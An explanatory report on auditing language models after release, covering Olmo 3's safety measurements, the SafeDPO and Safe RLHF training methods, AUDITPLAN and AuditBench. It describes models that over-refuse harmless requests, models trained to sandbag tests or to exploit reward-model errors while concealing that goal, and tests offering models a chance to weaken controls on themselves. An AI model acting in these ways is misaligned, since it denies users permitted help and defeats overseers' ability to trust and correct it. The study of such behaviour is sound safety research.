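# Auditing and monitoring aligned language models after release

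## Why a model that passed its safety tests must be tested again

Post-deployment monitoring of a language model is the continuing or repeated measurement of its behaviour while people use it. It supplements the tests that developers run before release, which check, for example, whether a chatbot refuses to help with a crime. Those tests measure the behaviour of one version of a system under test conditions. Within weeks, the developer may have updated the model, other companies may have built products on it, and users may have found uses for it that no one tested.

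### How a model acquires its safety behaviour

Companies keep much of their models' training history secret. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published the full training history of its Olmo 3 models, including the data, the code and saved copies of the model from every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

In pretraining, Olmo 3 learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. Two shorter training runs on selected material followed. These stages adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and produced a base model, which continues text fluently but does not consistently refuse harmful requests. The smaller Olmo 3 has seven billion weights. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave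 the base model of this size the harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test set. A grader, a language model instructed to label another model's outputs, marked 39.0% of the answers as unsafe.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for everyday chat, they used about 2.15 million prompts, roughly 110,000 of them from three safety datasets. After this stage, Latif and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 3.0%.

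Preference training comes next, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then generates answers, and the developers adjust its weights to make those with high reward-model scores more probable. Ettinger and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the weights to make chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. In many of their pairs, the chosen answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a model about fifty times smaller, so no human had to judge them. In a last round of reinforcement learning on chat, mathematics and code, a program or a judging model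 computed the rewards, for example by checking whether the answer to a sum was right.

Ettinger and colleagues chose which version to release by ranking the candidates by average test score, looking at the length of their answers, and then trying them out by hand. They call this last step a "vibe test", and it was meant to catch undesirable behaviour that the test suite didn't cover.

Safety did not improve steadily during training. On the developers' own safety score, where higher is safer, the seven-billion-weight Instruct model scored 89.5 after supervised fine-tuning, 89.9 after preference training and 87.6 at the end. Latif and colleagues found instead that preference training raised the rate of unsafe responses. Their finished model had an unsafe rate of 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and 9.8% on a second test set, AILuminate, where the rate had been 4.8% after fine-tuning. Both teams found the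 finished model somewhat less safe than the fine-tuned version, but they disagree about where the decline began. They used different prompts and graders, and the developers' 0.4-point rise after preference training could easily be noise. An auditor who tested only the fine-tuned version would still have reported a result that no longer applied to the model at release.

### What can change after release

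Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Olmo 3, run them and train them further. Companies that keep their weights private also retrain them, sometimes on material from real use. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) warns that if users' choices decide which outputs enter the next round of training, those choices act as a reward that nobody specified, which may conflict with the earlier safety training. The paper raises this as a concern, not as a measured effect.

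A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses deployed behaviour as a function, B = f(M, S, C). M is the weights. S is the scaffolding around them, such as memory, tools and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's message). C is the context, meaning who uses the system, for what, and under whose supervision. The paper gives the example of two hypothetical clinical assistants with identical weights. When asked about a drug interaction, one answers at once, while the other follows instructions to collect the patient's history, medication and allergies before making a recommendation. Testing the weights alone cannot reveal this difference.

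That example is a thought experiment, but Latif and colleagues measured a real case. The Qwen3 models have a "thinking" switch that makes them write out their reasoning before the answer. Turning it on, without changing the weights, raised the unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8% in the model with 1.7 billion weights and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the one with eight billion. The difference was statistically significant in the three smaller models but not in the largest.

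Operators can also tighten or loosen filters, the separate classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers, and connect new tools, such as a browser or a booking system. The serving software, which runs the model and passes on its output, can change too. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), an account of customer-service agents, reports that simulated conversations exposed a configuration without a tool-call parser, the component that turns the model's text into a working command. But the engineers had replaced every tool that could alter records with a mock version, so they did not test the live systems behind those tools.

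How people use a model also changes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, lists new applications, world events and the seasons among the causes.

### Audits, monitoring and access

A safety audit is a structured examination of a particular version of a model, or of its developer, against stated safety claims at a given time. Some writers use the word only for examinations by outsiders. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit of a leading developer as verification by a third party with deep access to non-public information. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that each finding state the conditions it depends on and expire when they are no longer met.

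Monitoring is a looser term. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology use it in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* for any measurement, continuous or not, taken once a system is at least partly in operation. It can mean watching production traffic, the real conversations and agent tasks that a model handles, or running a post-release test, in which someone sends chosen prompts to the live system and examines the replies.

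How far others can trust an audit depends partly on whether the auditors are internal to the developer or external, meaning they neither work for it nor answer to it. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests that when a product team examines its own product, the work should be called "evaluation" or "assurance" instead. Auditors also differ in how much access they have. Black-box access, which Diakopoulos treats as the minimum, lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal activations, so the auditor can, for instance, fine-tune a copy and see whether its safety training survives. Neither includes production traffic, so even an outsider with a model's complete weights may not know what people ask of it.

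### Why tests before release fall short

Williams and colleagues trace the weakness of conventional pre-release tests to narrow coverage, unrepresentative prompts and evaluation awareness.

Test coverage is narrow partly because a test suite contains only the situations its makers thought of, and partly because the suite is small compared with the number of queries in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day in use. To fully test an agent that acts through tools, a developer would have to run it on live systems, where it could do the damage that the test is supposed to foresee.

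Safety testers deliberately choose hard prompts to see how a model behaves under pressure. The failure rate on these prompts can't be used to estimate prevalence, which is the share of responses in real use that show the misbehaviour. In OpenAI's test of hateful content, which was built from prompts that had caused trouble before, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers in 15.9% of cases. In ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate was 38 in 100,000, about four hundred times lower.

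Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Exam-style questions can reveal a test, and so can a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". OpenAI's language-model detector identified nearly every conventional test as a test. Being able to recognize a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in one, but a tester who sees only good answers cannot tell whether the model would have answered as well outside the test.

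### What a clean sample can rule out

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer in one run and an unsafe one in another. The risk of a rare failure therefore has to be estimated as a probability.

Suppose a tester draws n conversations independently from the traffic of interest and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

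(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Medicine has used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credited it to Hanley and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read about a complication rate of zero.

If a model completes 100,000 test conversations without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the sample cannot show that. At 0.003%, a service that handles a billion conversations would have 30,000 failures.

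| Clean conversations in the sample | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per billion conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A sample of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it, but in a billion conversations it would occur about a hundred times.

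The rule also holds only if the grader misses nothing. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles. Failures that nobody has thought to look for need even more data. Williams and colleagues set a threshold of about 0.003% for noticing a new kind of misbehaviour, which required about 700,000 conversations. For that many conversations, 3/n would give a bound near 0.0004%. Their threshold is higher because they assumed that an audit would reliably spot a new pattern only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten such patterns at once.

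Moreover, n counts only conversations with one version of the system. If the weights or the system prompt change, the count strictly speaking restarts from zero, unless the developer can argue that the change does not affect the failure in question.

A sample of ordinary use is a poor guide to the risk from attackers, because it contains few attacks and attackers do not choose their prompts at random. They search for a prompt that works and then repeat it. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a fixed prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If that is 1%, a single trial will probably look safe, but someone who tries the prompt 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. To forecast the risk at larger numbers of queries, Jones and colleagues fitted a trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and extrapolated it. From 900 samples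 they predicted the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten. The method assumes that queries in the test and in deployment come from the same distribution. The simulated attackers also did not adapt to the model's replies, whereas real attackers do, and share what they find.

### The two questions

If a model must be examined again after each significant change, the effort each examination takes matters. An alignment pipeline is the sequence of data, models and training stages that turns a pretrained model into one that follows instructions and safety rules. A simpler pipeline, with fewer stages, auxiliary models and separate training signals, may make iterative audits easier. These are audits repeated after each change, with results compared between versions. SafeDPO is a simplified alternative to an older method, Safe RLHF, and we can compare what an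 auditor has to inspect in each. AuditBench, a collection of models with deliberately planted flaws, provides evidence on whether the training method affects how easily auditors find those flaws. The update histories of a healthcare assistant and of OpenAI's GPT-4o show how regressions, behaviours that were acceptable in one version and worse in the next, arise in practice.

Research, expert examinations and rules all bear on what outsiders must monitor once a model is in use. OpenAI's forecast of misbehaviour, which its researchers later checked against real conversations, helps show how much anyone can learn without production traffic. Black-box tests for silent changes help show what outsiders can detect unaided. Examinations by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and by the non-profit METR show what invited experts have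 found. The rules on access and reporting determine how much outsiders can demand without an invitation.

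## SafeDPO and Safe RLHF: what a shorter training pipeline changes for an auditor

Safe RLHF and SafeDPO are two methods for training a language model to be helpful while avoiding harmful answers. Both start from a supervised fine-tuned model. Safe RLHF then trains two scoring networks and runs reinforcement learning against them, while SafeDPO trains the model directly on pairs of answers in a single stage. The SafeDPO team at LG AI Research trained a model with each method from the same data and starting point, which allows a comparison of what an auditor would have to inspect.

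### Safe RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, a single reward model has to capture everything people want from an answer. In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues proposed Safe RLHF, which treats harm separately. Annotators compare two answers to each prompt and record which is more helpful, which is less harmful, and whether each is safe. Developers then train a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. They train the cost model to score unsafe answers above zero.

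Ideally, the developers would then solve this problem:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every answer y that the model can give.

Here x is the prompt, r the reward and c the cost. The model in training is π, and π_ref is the reference model, the fine-tuned model that π started from. The KL term measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for that distance.

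Enforcing the limit on every possible answer is impractical, so Safe RLHF limits only the average cost: E[c(x, y)] ≤ Ĉ, where the developers choose Ĉ. A model can stay within an average limit and still give unsafe answers. If 95 answers out of 100 have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of zero.

The training algorithm turns the limit into a penalty. It maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, and raises λ when the average cost exceeds the limit. In each round the model writes new answers, the reward and cost models score them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights. Two value networks estimate how much reward and cost an unfinished answer will collect. Training therefore uses six networks, counting the model being trained, the reference model, the reward and cost models, and the two value networks. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained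 Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) calls this approach "computationally expensive and often unstable".

### DPO and its implicit reward

DPO removes the reward model with the help of a mathematical identity. Without the safety constraint, the policy that maximises the objective above has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

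r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

A trained model and its reference therefore imply a reward for every answer, even if nobody trained a reward model. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, puts the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. Writing s(y) for β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], the DPO loss for one pair is

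L = −log σ(s(y_w) − s(y_l)).

Training reduces the average of this loss over all pairs. The loss does not account for safety, so if annotators found a dangerous answer more helpful, DPO trains the model towards it.

### How SafeDPO uses the safety labels

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the strict version of the problem, in which no unsafe answer is acceptable. They give every unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity. Any safe answer then beats any unsafe one, so the safety labels alone determine the order of a mixed pair and there is no need for a cost model. SafeDPO applies a rule to each pair before training:

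- if the preferred answer is safe, keep the pair;
- if the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them;
- if both are unsafe, discard the pair.

Four invented pairs show the rule at work.

| Prompt | Answer marked more helpful | Other answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I get a wine stain out of a shirt? | Detailed instructions (safe) | "Try soap" (safe) | Keep |
| How can I tell if a cheque is forged? | A list of warning signs (safe) | Instructions for forging one (unsafe) | Keep |
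| How do I get into my neighbour's locked shed? | Steps for picking the lock (unsafe) | Advice to ask the neighbour (safe) | Swap |
| How can I frighten my ex-partner? | A detailed plan (unsafe) | A shorter plan (unsafe) | Discard |

An earlier preprint by Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), also titled *SafeDPO*, uses a slightly different rule. It swaps the answers only if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and keeps all other pairs as they are. Under that rule the fourth pair stays in the training data, and the model learns to prefer the detailed plan to the shorter one. The 2026 version doesn't mention the change, and the two versions report the same rounded headline results. An auditor who knew only that a developer had "used SafeDPO" would need the code or the processed training file to find out what the model had learned from pairs like the fourth.

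SafeDPO also adds a safety margin, Δ, to the loss for mixed pairs. With h = 1 for an unsafe answer and h = 0 for a safe one, the loss after any swap becomes

L = −log σ(s(y_w) − s(y_l) − (h_l − h_w) · Δ).

In the stain example both answers are safe, so the margin disappears. In the cheque and shed examples it applies in full.

In the shed example, the advice to ask the neighbour is now in first place. Suppose that partway through training, the model is twice as likely as the reference model to give this answer and half as likely to give the lock-picking answer. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, s is 0.1 · ln 2 ≈ 0.069 for the safe answer and −0.069 for the unsafe one, a gap of about 0.139.

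Without a margin: L = −ln σ(0.139) ≈ 0.626.

With Δ = 10: L = −ln σ(0.139 − 10) ≈ 9.861.

The strength of the next adjustment is proportional to 1 − σ(·), which is 0.47 without the margin and 0.99995 with it. Without a margin, adjustments weaken as the gap grows, but with Δ = 10 they stay near full strength until the gap approaches 10. By then the odds of the safe answer against the unsafe one would be e^100 times what they were at the start of training.

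### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset with about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Each entry has a prompt, two answers and all the labels that Safe RLHF needs. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model in the Llama 2 family.

The SafeDPO paper compared its method with Safe RLHF and three versions of DPO. One version was trained on the helpfulness comparisons, another on the harmlessness comparisons, and the third, "Filtered DPO", on the helpfulness comparisons that remained after removing every pair with an unsafe preferred answer. The paper also tested published models trained with SACPO, which trains first for helpfulness and then for safety, and with P-SACPO, which merges the models from those two steps. A public cost model and GPT-4 judged the answers. A public reward model scored helpfulness on a scale that sets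 the fine-tuned starting model at 0 and helpfulness-only DPO at 10.

| Method | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) | Helpfulness | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 45.5% | 53.0% | 0 | not reported |
| DPO, helpfulness | 37.6% | 43.4% | 10 | 0% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 75.7% | 83.8% | 0.5 | 4.0% |
| Filtered DPO | 49.8% | 58.7% | 9.1 | 0.4% |
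| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 4.2 | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 89.6% | 96.1% | 2.8 | 2.4% |
| P-SACPO | 85.5% | 94.1% | 3.9 | 1.2% |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 4.6 | 12.4% |

Filtered DPO would drop the shed example, while SafeDPO swaps its preferred and rejected answers and trains on it. Adding the margin to filtered DPO raised its share of safe answers to only about 62%, whereas SafeDPO roughly matched Safe RLHF even without the margin (Δ = 0). Most of the safety gain therefore comes from the swapped pairs, so an auditor with limited time should read those first.

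GPT-4's perfect score is based on 798 answers per method, so by the 3/n rule the true failure rate on prompts of this kind could still be as high as about 0.4%. Human annotators were less generous than GPT-4. Five of them judged two answers from each method to each of 100 test questions, and rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, against 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the starting model. With 200 answers per method, a difference of 1.1 points is well within sampling error. The annotators rated half the answers from each safety method helpful, against 86.8% for the starting model, partly because they had been told to count a refusal of a harmful request as unhelpful.

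The same recipe gave similar results on models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights. The cost model rated between 95.5% and 97.9% of each model's answers as safe. All of these models learned from the same dataset, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of harm.

XSTest, a public test of excessive caution, shows the drawback of the strict rule. It has 250 harmless prompts, many of which only look dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers to the unsafe prompts, while 15.5% of Safe RLHF's answers were unsafe. But SafeDPO fully or partly refused 31 of the harmless prompts, compared with eight for Safe RLHF. For example, the SafeDPO model recommended contacting an IT professional when asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and it advised against crushing an empty soda can.

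### The case for a simpler pipeline

The argument that simplicity makes repeated audits easier is an inference from how the methods work, and neither SafeDPO paper makes it. In the 2025 preprint's statement on broader impacts, Kim and colleagues say that the method needs fewer labels and less computing, and that other developers can adopt it easily. They also warn that someone could use it to suppress harmless content, and that flawed safety data could create "a false sense of security". The 2026 version has no impact statement. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) makes the closest published claim, describing its light pipeline as well suited to refinement after deployment, with human oversight still "indispensable". That claim is about refining a model rather than auditing it.

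It begins with the number of things an auditor has to identify, store and compare between versions.

| | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Networks used in training | Model, reference, reward model, cost model, two value networks | Model, reference |
| Human labels | Helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons, safety labels | Helpfulness comparisons, safety labels |
| Answers the model learns from | New ones in every round | A fixed set of pairs |
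| Settings beyond those of DPO | Settings for two scoring models, reinforcement learning and the cost limit | Δ |
| Training time after fine-tuning | 35,200 seconds (9.8 hours) | 1,388 seconds (23 minutes) |

SafeDPO's fixed set of pairs may be the most useful of these differences to an auditor. An auditor who has the dataset can reapply the keep, swap or discard rule, count the swaps for each kind of harm, and list every pair that differs between two versions. Safe RLHF trains the model on answers it generates during the run. Unless the developer logged those answers, the auditor would have to repeat the run, and random sampling could still produce different ones.

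Fewer parts also leave fewer places for a regression to start. If a new version of a model trained with Safe RLHF gives worse medical advice than the last one, the cause could lie in any of three sets of labels, either scoring model, the cost limit or the reinforcement learning settings. These parts also interact. If a retrained cost model gives slightly lower scores overall, the same cost limit will permit more harm than before. If a developer changed all seven parts at once, there would be 2⁷ = 128 combinations of old and new. With SafeDPO, the possible causes are the two sets of labels and the training settings, which makes eight combinations. An investigator would rarely test every combination, but the shorter list makes a conclusive search more realistic.

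Such a search requires retraining, and Kim and colleagues found that the full Safe RLHF pipeline took about 25 times as long as SafeDPO on a machine with 16 A100 processors. Their grading prompt lists 14 kinds of harm. To learn how much the training examples for each kind contribute, an auditor could retrain the model 14 times, leaving out one kind each time. At the speeds they measured, this would take about five and a half hours with SafeDPO and nearly six days with Safe RLHF. The ratio may not hold elsewhere, since they had to reduce the batch size for Safe RLHF to fit it into memory.

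SafeDPO's results also varied less between runs. Across three random seeds, the standard error of the average cost was 0.13 for SafeDPO and 0.63 for Safe RLHF. When results vary between runs of the same training procedure, it is harder to tell whether a change to the data had any effect. Three seeds are too few to estimate the spread reliably, but Safe RLHF would be expected to vary more because it has more sources of randomness.

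All these advantages require the training data, the reference model and enough computing power, which usually only the developer or an auditor with deep access has. Someone who can only send prompts to the finished model gains nothing directly from a shorter pipeline.

### What an auditor loses without a reward model

A reward model or cost model is an extra thing to check, but an auditor can also test it directly. For example, an auditor could submit a thousand answers about self-harm to a cost model and see whether it gives dangerous ones a low cost. A low cost for a dangerous answer would reveal a flaw in the training signal before anyone found a prompt that triggers it in the finished model.

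SafeDPO leaves an auditor with only the implicit reward. Computing it requires the probabilities that both the trained model and the reference model give to an answer, which in practice usually means having both sets of weights. If the developer has deleted the reference model, the auditor can't compute the reward. Even with both models, the prompt-dependent term β · log Z(x) remains unknown, so the auditor can compare two answers to the same prompt but can't compare scores across prompts. The implicit reward also combines helpfulness and safety into one number, so a low score could mean that an answer is dangerous or just unhelpful. Safe RLHF keeps these judgments in separate models.

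Developers can still use the implicit reward. The method in *CompassDPO* (2026) tracks the gap between the implicit rewards of the two answers in each pair and uses it during training to limit the effect of unreliable comparisons. An auditor with both sets of weights could look for suspicious pairs in a similar way.

Explicit reward models can also mislead. Kim and colleagues tested their models with public scoring models that closely resemble the ones Safe RLHF was trained against. Safe RLHF scored 10 out of 10 for helpfulness on these, and SafeDPO only 1.3. The advantage disappeared with other judges, because part of what Safe RLHF gained by training against its own scoring models did not carry over to them. An auditor who relied on those scoring models would have overrated Safe RLHF. But comparing their scores with those of independent judges exposed the problem, and that check is harder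 to make without a reward model.

### Proofs about the optimum and networks in practice

Kim and colleagues prove that the best solution to SafeDPO's training problem gives unsafe answers zero probability. The proof assumes that the reference model gives safe answers some minimum probability for every prompt, which is reasonable because a refusal counts as safe. They also prove that Δ does not change the best solution.

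An auditor examines a finite network, in this case one trained for three passes over the data. The network's output function gives every token some probability above zero, so the network can approach the theoretical solution but never reach it. The cost model still rated 3.1% of SafeDPO's answers unsafe, and human annotators rated 5.7% unsafe. In theory, the margin Δ does not affect the result, but setting it to 50 made the trained model less helpful. *BSO* (2026), a paper on a competing method, describes the margin as a heuristic addition that does not follow from the training objective. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, report that safety training still suffers from "severe overfitting", meaning that a model fits its training examples better than new ones. They attribute this to a difference in how well the model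 comprehends the preferred and the rejected answers, and adjust the strength of training on each.

The proof gives an auditor a clear standard because any unsafe answer departs from the intended result. A limit on average cost is less clear, since a few unsafe answers may be consistent with it. But the proof only covers what the method aims for, so it isn't evidence that a particular version achieved it.

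### When the labels are wrong

In SafeDPO, a single wrong label can reverse which answer the model is trained to prefer. Suppose an annotator mistakenly marks the lock-picking instructions in the shed example as safe. Both answers then count as safe, so SafeDPO keeps the original preference order and trains the model to explain how to pick the lock. If the annotator also marks the advice to ask the neighbour as unsafe, the margin applies, and SafeDPO trains the model towards the dangerous answer at nearly full strength.

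Mistakes in the other direction encourage needless refusals. If an annotator marks the detailed instructions for removing a stain as unsafe, SafeDPO reverses the preference and trains the model strongly against the more useful answer. Safe RLHF's cost model learns from many labels, so it may average out isolated errors like this one, but it would still learn an error that annotators make consistently.

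*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different weakness, which is that most methods of this type treat safety as a single quantity and apply it equally to every pair. The resulting model can look safe on average while remaining relatively unsafe in a minority of harm categories. Cat-DPO sets a separate margin for each category and adjusts it during training. SafeDPO uses one margin for all categories, so an auditor should ask for results by category and not rely on the overall rate.

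A developer can make the labels easier to inspect. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had a language model answer simple questions about each prompt and response, such as whether the user asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn the stored answers into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines which response is preferred. Anyone with the records can recompute the label without running the language model again and see which rule produced it.

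A label that auditors can reproduce may still be wrong. One rule classes a refusal as justified if the prompt concerns a sensitive topic and asks for a specific method. If the language model misread a harmless prompt as sensitive, the rule will produce the wrong verdict every time. In a test on 200 prompts, the language model returned unusable output for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. A model trained on 465 pairs labelled this way refused an average of 85% of toxic prompts across five training runs. It also refused 41% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. Auditors can use the records to find which labels contributed to that result, but someone still has to judge whether those labels were correct.

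### Behavioural tests cost the same

A shorter pipeline does not reduce the number of conversations needed to test the finished model. If an auditor finds no failures in a sample of 100,000 conversations, the bound on the failure rate is the same whether training took 23 minutes or ten hours. Comparing versions can also require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 3% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 5,300 independent answers from each version.

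Testing an agent requires simulating whole tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 automated audits in each of 16 scenarios, or 320 per model. Each scenario gave the model a task and an unrelated opportunity to weaken a control over itself. The developers discarded runs in which the model seemed to recognize the test, the set-up was faulty, the model never reached the decision, or there was too little evidence of what had happened. The effort such an audit takes depends on the scenarios and the checks on each run, and a simpler training method would change neither.

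None of these training methods makes such tests unnecessary. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* that models remain vulnerable to requests that disguise a harmful purpose, whether developers trained them with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or DPO. Fast retraining could even increase the total work, because a developer who can produce a new version in 23 minutes may release more of them, and every release needs its own tests.

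The saving therefore comes mainly after a test has found a problem, when someone has to trace the cause and try a correction.

### AUDITPLAN: adding structure to help the auditor

*AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) takes the opposite approach, adding parts to the pipeline to make a model's decisions easier to check. Before each answer, the model writes a short plan in a fixed format. The plan labels the prompt as benign, as a jailbreak (an attempt to get round the safety rules) or as an attempt to extract secret information. It also states whether the model will answer, refuse or deflect, and lists any constraints. The operator logs the plan, and the user sees only the answer.

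A program then checks whether the plan has the right format, whether the label and the action suit the prompt, and whether the answer matches the chosen action. It can check the label and the action only on prompts whose correct category is already known, such as those in a test set. On live traffic, it can check only the format and whether the answer matches the chosen action.

The SafeDPO model refused to explain how to kill a Python process. Kim and colleagues suspect that the word "kill" triggered the refusal, but they have only the final answer. A plan would show whether the model had classed the question as dangerous or had classed it as benign and refused anyway. The first error would suggest adding training examples with misleading words, while the second would suggest a problem with how the model chooses its action.

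Jampani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on prompts with written plans to teach it the format, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The main part of the reward is +2 points for a safe answer with a correct plan, −0.5 for a safe answer with an incorrect plan, and −2 for an unsafe answer after a correct plan. A model therefore cannot get the full reward by refusing everything, because its plan would be wrong on harmless prompts.

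The AUDITPLAN paper tested its method on 900 prompts, divided equally between jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets and harmless requests. The comparison model was the same three-billion-parameter model, trained with a reward that simply added the scores for plan and answer. Jailbreaks succeeded 24.0% of the time against the comparison model and 11.6% against AUDITPLAN. The comparison model refused 11.0% of harmless prompts, while AUDITPLAN refused 2.0%. A model trained with reinforcement learning on answers alone, with no plan, refused 15.6%.

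The extra structure means an auditor must also keep track of the plan format, the written examples, five further reward scores and the prompts for a judging model. The tests covered only single messages, not longer conversations in which an attacker adapts. A match between plan and answer is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the model could have arrived at both for a reason the plan leaves out. The plans stay in the operator's log, so an outside auditor has to ask for them.

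AUDITPLAN still weakens the case for simplicity as a general rule. The number of training stages affects how hard it is to trace a change to its cause, while records of intermediate decisions affect how much an auditor can learn from a single failure. A developer could keep good records of a short pipeline or almost none of a long one.

### How close current systems come to either method

Published accounts of large models describe pipelines that differ from both SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. Olmo 3's training, for example, uses both DPO and reinforcement learning, so DPO is an added stage and the pipeline still needs separate reward signals.

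OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models with a method called deliberative alignment, which it describes in passages quoted at length in *On Deliberative Alignment*, an article on the forum LessWrong. The company trained the models on the text of its safety policies and taught them to reason about the relevant passages before answering, without using human-written reasoning or answers as examples. The o-series is no longer OpenAI's latest line of models, and the company's current pipeline may differ. Lyu and Rahmani group deliberative alignment with two other recent methods, rule-based rewards and safe-completion training. They note that in all three, a language model with written instructions decides during training whether an answer follows the rules.

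That language model serves much the same purpose as the cost model in Safe RLHF, but its standards are partly set out in a written policy that people can read and edit. An auditor comparing two versions of such a system would need the policy text, the grading model and its instructions used for each version. A small change to any of them could affect what the next model learns, even if the training data and all other settings stayed the same.

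## AuditBench: whether the training method decides how easily flaws are found

It is hard to use released models to study how the training method affects how easily flaws are found, because nobody has a complete list of those models' flaws. Researchers instead plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. They call this an auditing game.

### From human teams to investigator agents

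In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, by giving answers that score well even where people would not like them, and to conceal this objective. They then ran an auditing game in which three of four human teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

A team that included Marks later built a replica of this model. According to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the team used documents about the errors, example conversations, and DPO to suppress disclosure. The replica had 52 behaviours that served the same objective. When Shenoy and colleagues asked it 100 general questions, its answers disclosed two of the behaviours.

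Auditors sometimes lose these games. In a game from the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on ability tests, and a second team tried to detect them. Shenoy and colleagues report that none of ten detection methods reliably identified the sandbagging models.

Human teams are also poorly suited to comparing auditing tools, because a team that knows the answer cannot play again. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with investigator agents, language models that question another model and run auditing tools on it without human help. One of their agents played the game that Marks and colleagues devised. It found the root cause in 10–13% of attempts, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, and in 42% when another agent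 pooled the findings of several investigations. A different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten behaviours that Bricken and colleagues had planted in other models.

These early games used too few target models to separate the effect of the training method from the peculiarities of each flaw.

### How AuditBench plants and conceals a flaw

AuditBench has 56 target models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 flaws and planted each in four ways, combining two methods of planting a flaw with two methods of training the model not to confess it. All 56 models start from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

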